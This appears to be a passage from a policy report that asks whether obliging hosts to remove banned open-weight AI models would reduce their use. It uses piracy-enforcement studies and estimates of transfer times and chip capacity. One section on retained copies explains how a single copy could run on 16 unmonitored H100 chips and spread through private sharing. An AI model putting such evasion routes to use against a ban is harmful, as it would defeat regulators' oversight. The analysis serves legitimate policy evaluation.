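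The authority also has to estimate what would have happened without the ban, because people lose interest in old models anyway. Suppose monthly downloads of a banned model fall from 100,000 to 10,000, while downloads of similar lawful models fall from 100,000 to 80,000. The banned model would probably have fallen to about 80,000 too, so the ban reduced its downloads by 87.5%, not 90%. However, people who lose access to the banned model may switch to the lawful ones, which would raise the comparison figure and make the ban look more effective than it was. The authority could reduce this problem by choosing lawful models that few people would use as a replacement.

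### What happened when pirate film sites closed

Economists have studied what people did after they lost access to pirated films, and their work is the closest evidence on the second outcome.

Megaupload was a storage site that held about 25 petabytes (25,000 terabytes) of users' files, many of them pirated, until the US government shut it down in January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compares digital film sales in 12 countries. In December 2011, 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with fewer than 2% in the US. If the closure led people to pay for films, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular, and they did. There was no such pattern at the same time the following year. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. They measured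 sales, so we can't tell from this estimate how many people stopped pirating. The estimate also includes the effect of other storage sites becoming more cautious after the closure.

German police had less success when they seized kino.to in June 2011. The site had 79% of the German market for pirate streaming, but it mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, and those stayed online. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the browsing of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Visits to pirate sites fell by 27% among people who had used kino.to, but by only 4.5% among Germans as a whole, compared with the other three countries. Traffic began to recover after about five weeks and had almost returned to its old level by the end of the year. Publicity also drew some people to pirate sites, with visits rising by about 35% among Germans who had never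 used kino.to but read news about its closure.

In Britain, courts ordered internet access providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, whom the blocks affected less. Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80–95% each time. After the Pirate Bay block, its users turned to other pirate sites and virtual private networks, with no lasting increase in paying for films. After the two larger blocks, users of the blocked sites used paid services more. Danaher and colleagues think the number of sites blocked explains the difference, because people who lose one site usually know another, but people who lose many have to find a replacement and learn to use it.

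| Action | Did enforcers remove the films? | Pirate use | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| kino.to closed, 2011 | No | Down 4.5% among all Germans | No clear change |
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | Yes | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
| Pirate Bay blocked in Britain, 2012 | No | Users moved to other pirate sites | No lasting rise |
| 19 sites blocked in Britain, 2013 | No | Down at other storage sites, but not at other torrent sites | Up |
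| 53 sites blocked in Britain, 2014 | No | Down at other pirate sites too | Visits to paid sites up 7–12% among affected users |
| MegafilmesHD closed in Brazil, 2015 | No | Visits to similar sites up 20% among affected users | Netflix visits up 6% among affected users |

The Brazilian figures are from Danaher, Hersh and Smith's *From Bootleg to Binge* (2025), which followed 2,557 people for six months. Men and professionals were more likely to move to another pirate site, while students and unemployed people were less likely to turn to Netflix.

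How much total piracy fell is harder to establish. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith reports a drop of 22% among people affected by the 2014 British blocks and 16% among all users. These figures come from an earlier version of the research. In the published version, Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the effect on unblocked pirate sites, because heavy users were already visiting those sites less before the blocks. The 16% figure is still several times the German one, which fits the idea that closing many sites works better than closing one.

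Later research in India and Brazil supports the finding about lawful use. Blocks of 173 to 380 sites raised visits to lawful services by 3.1–8.1%, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. In Brazil the block also sent people to other pirate sites. Most of this research covers only a few months, and an Italian study of more than two dozen blocked sites found that the effect wore off, as it had with kino.to.

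Much of the favorable evidence comes from a research center at Carnegie Mellon University that receives about $1 million a year from the American film industry. The researchers say the industry has no influence on their results, and they did publish the unfavorable finding about the Pirate Bay. But a government that wanted convincing figures on weights should itself pay for the research and let outsiders check the data.

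### What carries over to model weights

A hosting duty resembles the Megaupload closure more than a website block, because the host deletes the file. Research on piracy suggests this is an advantage. Danaher and colleagues sorted earlier studies by whether enforcers had removed the pirated files or only cut off a route to them. All three studies of removal found that sales of at least some titles rose. In one, a company sent takedown notices for pirated books and had the pirated copies removed from search results, and sales of those books rose by 15%. Two studies of cutting off a single route found no lasting benefit.

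However, removal worked against Megaupload partly because its collection was so hard to replace. At one gigabit per second, uploading its 25 petabytes would take more than six years. Uploading a one-terabyte model at that speed takes 2.2 hours, so one person can put a banned model back online in an afternoon.

Film pirates also need a steady supply. Someone who watches two pirated films a week has to visit a site about a hundred times a year, so losing a convenient site is a repeated nuisance. A person needs to download a model only once and can then use it for years, so one long search might be worth the trouble for someone who expects to use it every day.

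On the other hand, the largest models need expensive chips, whereas anybody with a laptop can watch a film. Most people who want to use one of these models therefore have to pay a company that runs it, and a company with customers and a bank account is easier to find than someone watching films at home. So a hosting duty that covered paid use could reduce the use of very large models by more than the piracy studies suggest. It would probably reduce the use of models small enough to run on a laptop by less.

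The effect of piracy enforcement on lawful use is also hard to apply to banned models. A film pirate who gives up can buy the same film, but nobody can buy lawful access to a banned model. People who wanted help with emails or programming could switch to a permitted model and hardly notice the difference, but those who wanted the ability that led to the ban would have no lawful substitute, so they would have the most reason to keep looking for the weights.

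The British results suggest that the main hosts should all have to remove a model on the same day. If only Hugging Face removed it, its users would probably move to other hosts, as kino.to's users did. After kino.to closed, two other sites each took about a third of the market and 17 smaller ones shared the rest, which left the police with more targets than before. Hosts in countries outside the treaty could still offer the model even if every host inside it complied on time.

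### One copy and sixteen chips

A single retained copy can keep a model in use. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 2.2 hours. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 gigabytes in total. That is enough to hold the model, with 280 gigabytes left for the text it is processing.

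Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group. One set of sixteen could serve many customers at once, so its owner could sell access to people who had neither the weights nor the chips.

The largest models, such as Kimi K3, don't fit. Somebody could still run one by compressing the weights further, which would reduce quality somewhat, or by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which would slow its answers. The limit on chips would therefore make such a model harder to use but wouldn't prevent its use.

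One copy can also become many without any host. Sending the terabyte to one other person takes about 22 hours over a home connection that uploads at 100 megabits per second. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person each day, there would be 1,024 copies after ten days (2¹⁰). Most people wouldn't bother, but a few dozen who did would be enough to keep the model in circulation.

### Who would lose the model

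Businesses would be the most affected. A bank or software company that built a product on banned weights would have to hide them from auditors, customers and staff, any of whom might report it. A permitted model would usually cost it less than the legal risk. Companies that sell access to banned weights would be in the same position.

Casual users would mostly stop too, since many people use whatever the hub or an app offers them. The duty would also discourage people who make derivatives for recognition, because they would have nowhere prominent to publish their work.

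Hosting liability would have little effect on people who already had the weights, or on a foreign intelligence service. A criminal group with some technical skill would need to find only one working link. Some enthusiasts might share the file because they object to the ban on principle.

The fall in total downloads could be a poor guide to safety. Suppose 100,000 people would download a model over the next year, and 20 of them want to do serious harm with it. Hosting liability stops 90% of the ordinary users but only 5 of the 20, because the other 15 search harder. Downloads fall by about 90%, but the number of dangerous users who get the model falls by only 25%.

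Which of these two percentages matters depends on the harm. The danger from careless businesses, petty fraud or bored teenagers grows with the number of users, so a fall of 90% is a great success. But if one skilled person could use the model to start an epidemic, 15 such people with access are still far too many.

### The dispute over what reduced access is worth

Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that a government can keep companies from hosting or using a model even if people go on downloading it. The response of Apple, Google and Oracle to the TikTok law supports this claim for large companies. Their employees are less certain to comply. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Those staff were breaking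 a company rule, not the law, and many were probably just opening a chatbot's website, which is much easier than secretly running a one-terabyte model at work.

Barnett is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, so stopping most companies isn't enough. He thinks such a model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. A government also couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, since nobody has found a reliable way to verify deletion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* likewise warns that open weights have "no undo button" and proposes that developers release a model only after showing it is safe enough.

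Mollick's and Barnett's positions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A government could end nearly all commercial use of a model and still be unable to stop a determined group from running it. Barnett also allows that removal might prevent the worst outcome in one case, where only a small group has received the weights and the authorities might be able to step in before the weights spread further. A hosting duty would be most valuable at that point, so the authority should track how many people download a leaked model before its removal, as well as how many hours the removal takes.

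Gomes (2026) makes a different objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restricting open weights can make people less safe. Gomes argues that if governments take away access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to private copies, unapproved tools at work and foreign providers, where nobody can see what they are doing. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign companies. Gomes would rather govern the chips that run the models, for example with built-in mechanisms that verify how people use them.

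A hub's download counter gives the authority a rough idea of how popular a model is. If users moved to private sharing, recorded downloads would fall faster than actual use, and the authority might mistake its own loss of information for success. Torrent counts and interviews with users would help correct the error.

Gomes has less evidence that restriction increases the danger. The paper relies mainly on chip smuggling and the Gartner survey, and neither concerns people who lost access to a particular open model. The objection is also stronger against a compute cap that removed every large open-weight model than against a ban on a short list of dangerous ones. Under a short list, people would still have thousands of lawful models, and few people would need to obtain one illegally.

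### How old weights lose their value

Use of a banned model would fall somewhat even without the ban, as people moved to newer models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Older models also become poor value. Gomes cites a Stanford report that found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Few people would take a legal risk to run an old model if a better one was lawful and almost free.

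But a treaty that stopped developers from training better models would slow this process. The banned weights might remain among the best available, so people would still have reason to want them. At the rates of improvement Barnett cites, developers could train a model as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B under the MIRI draft's cap after five to 18 months. The draft's restrictions on research could make the wait much longer.

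A model can remain dangerous after most people stop downloading it. If it can find flaws in today's software, it becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix those flaws. But a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus will explain it just as well in ten years, although better vaccines might reduce the harm. When an entry on the banned list comes up for renewal, the authority should therefore test the model against current defenses, even if hardly anybody still downloads it.
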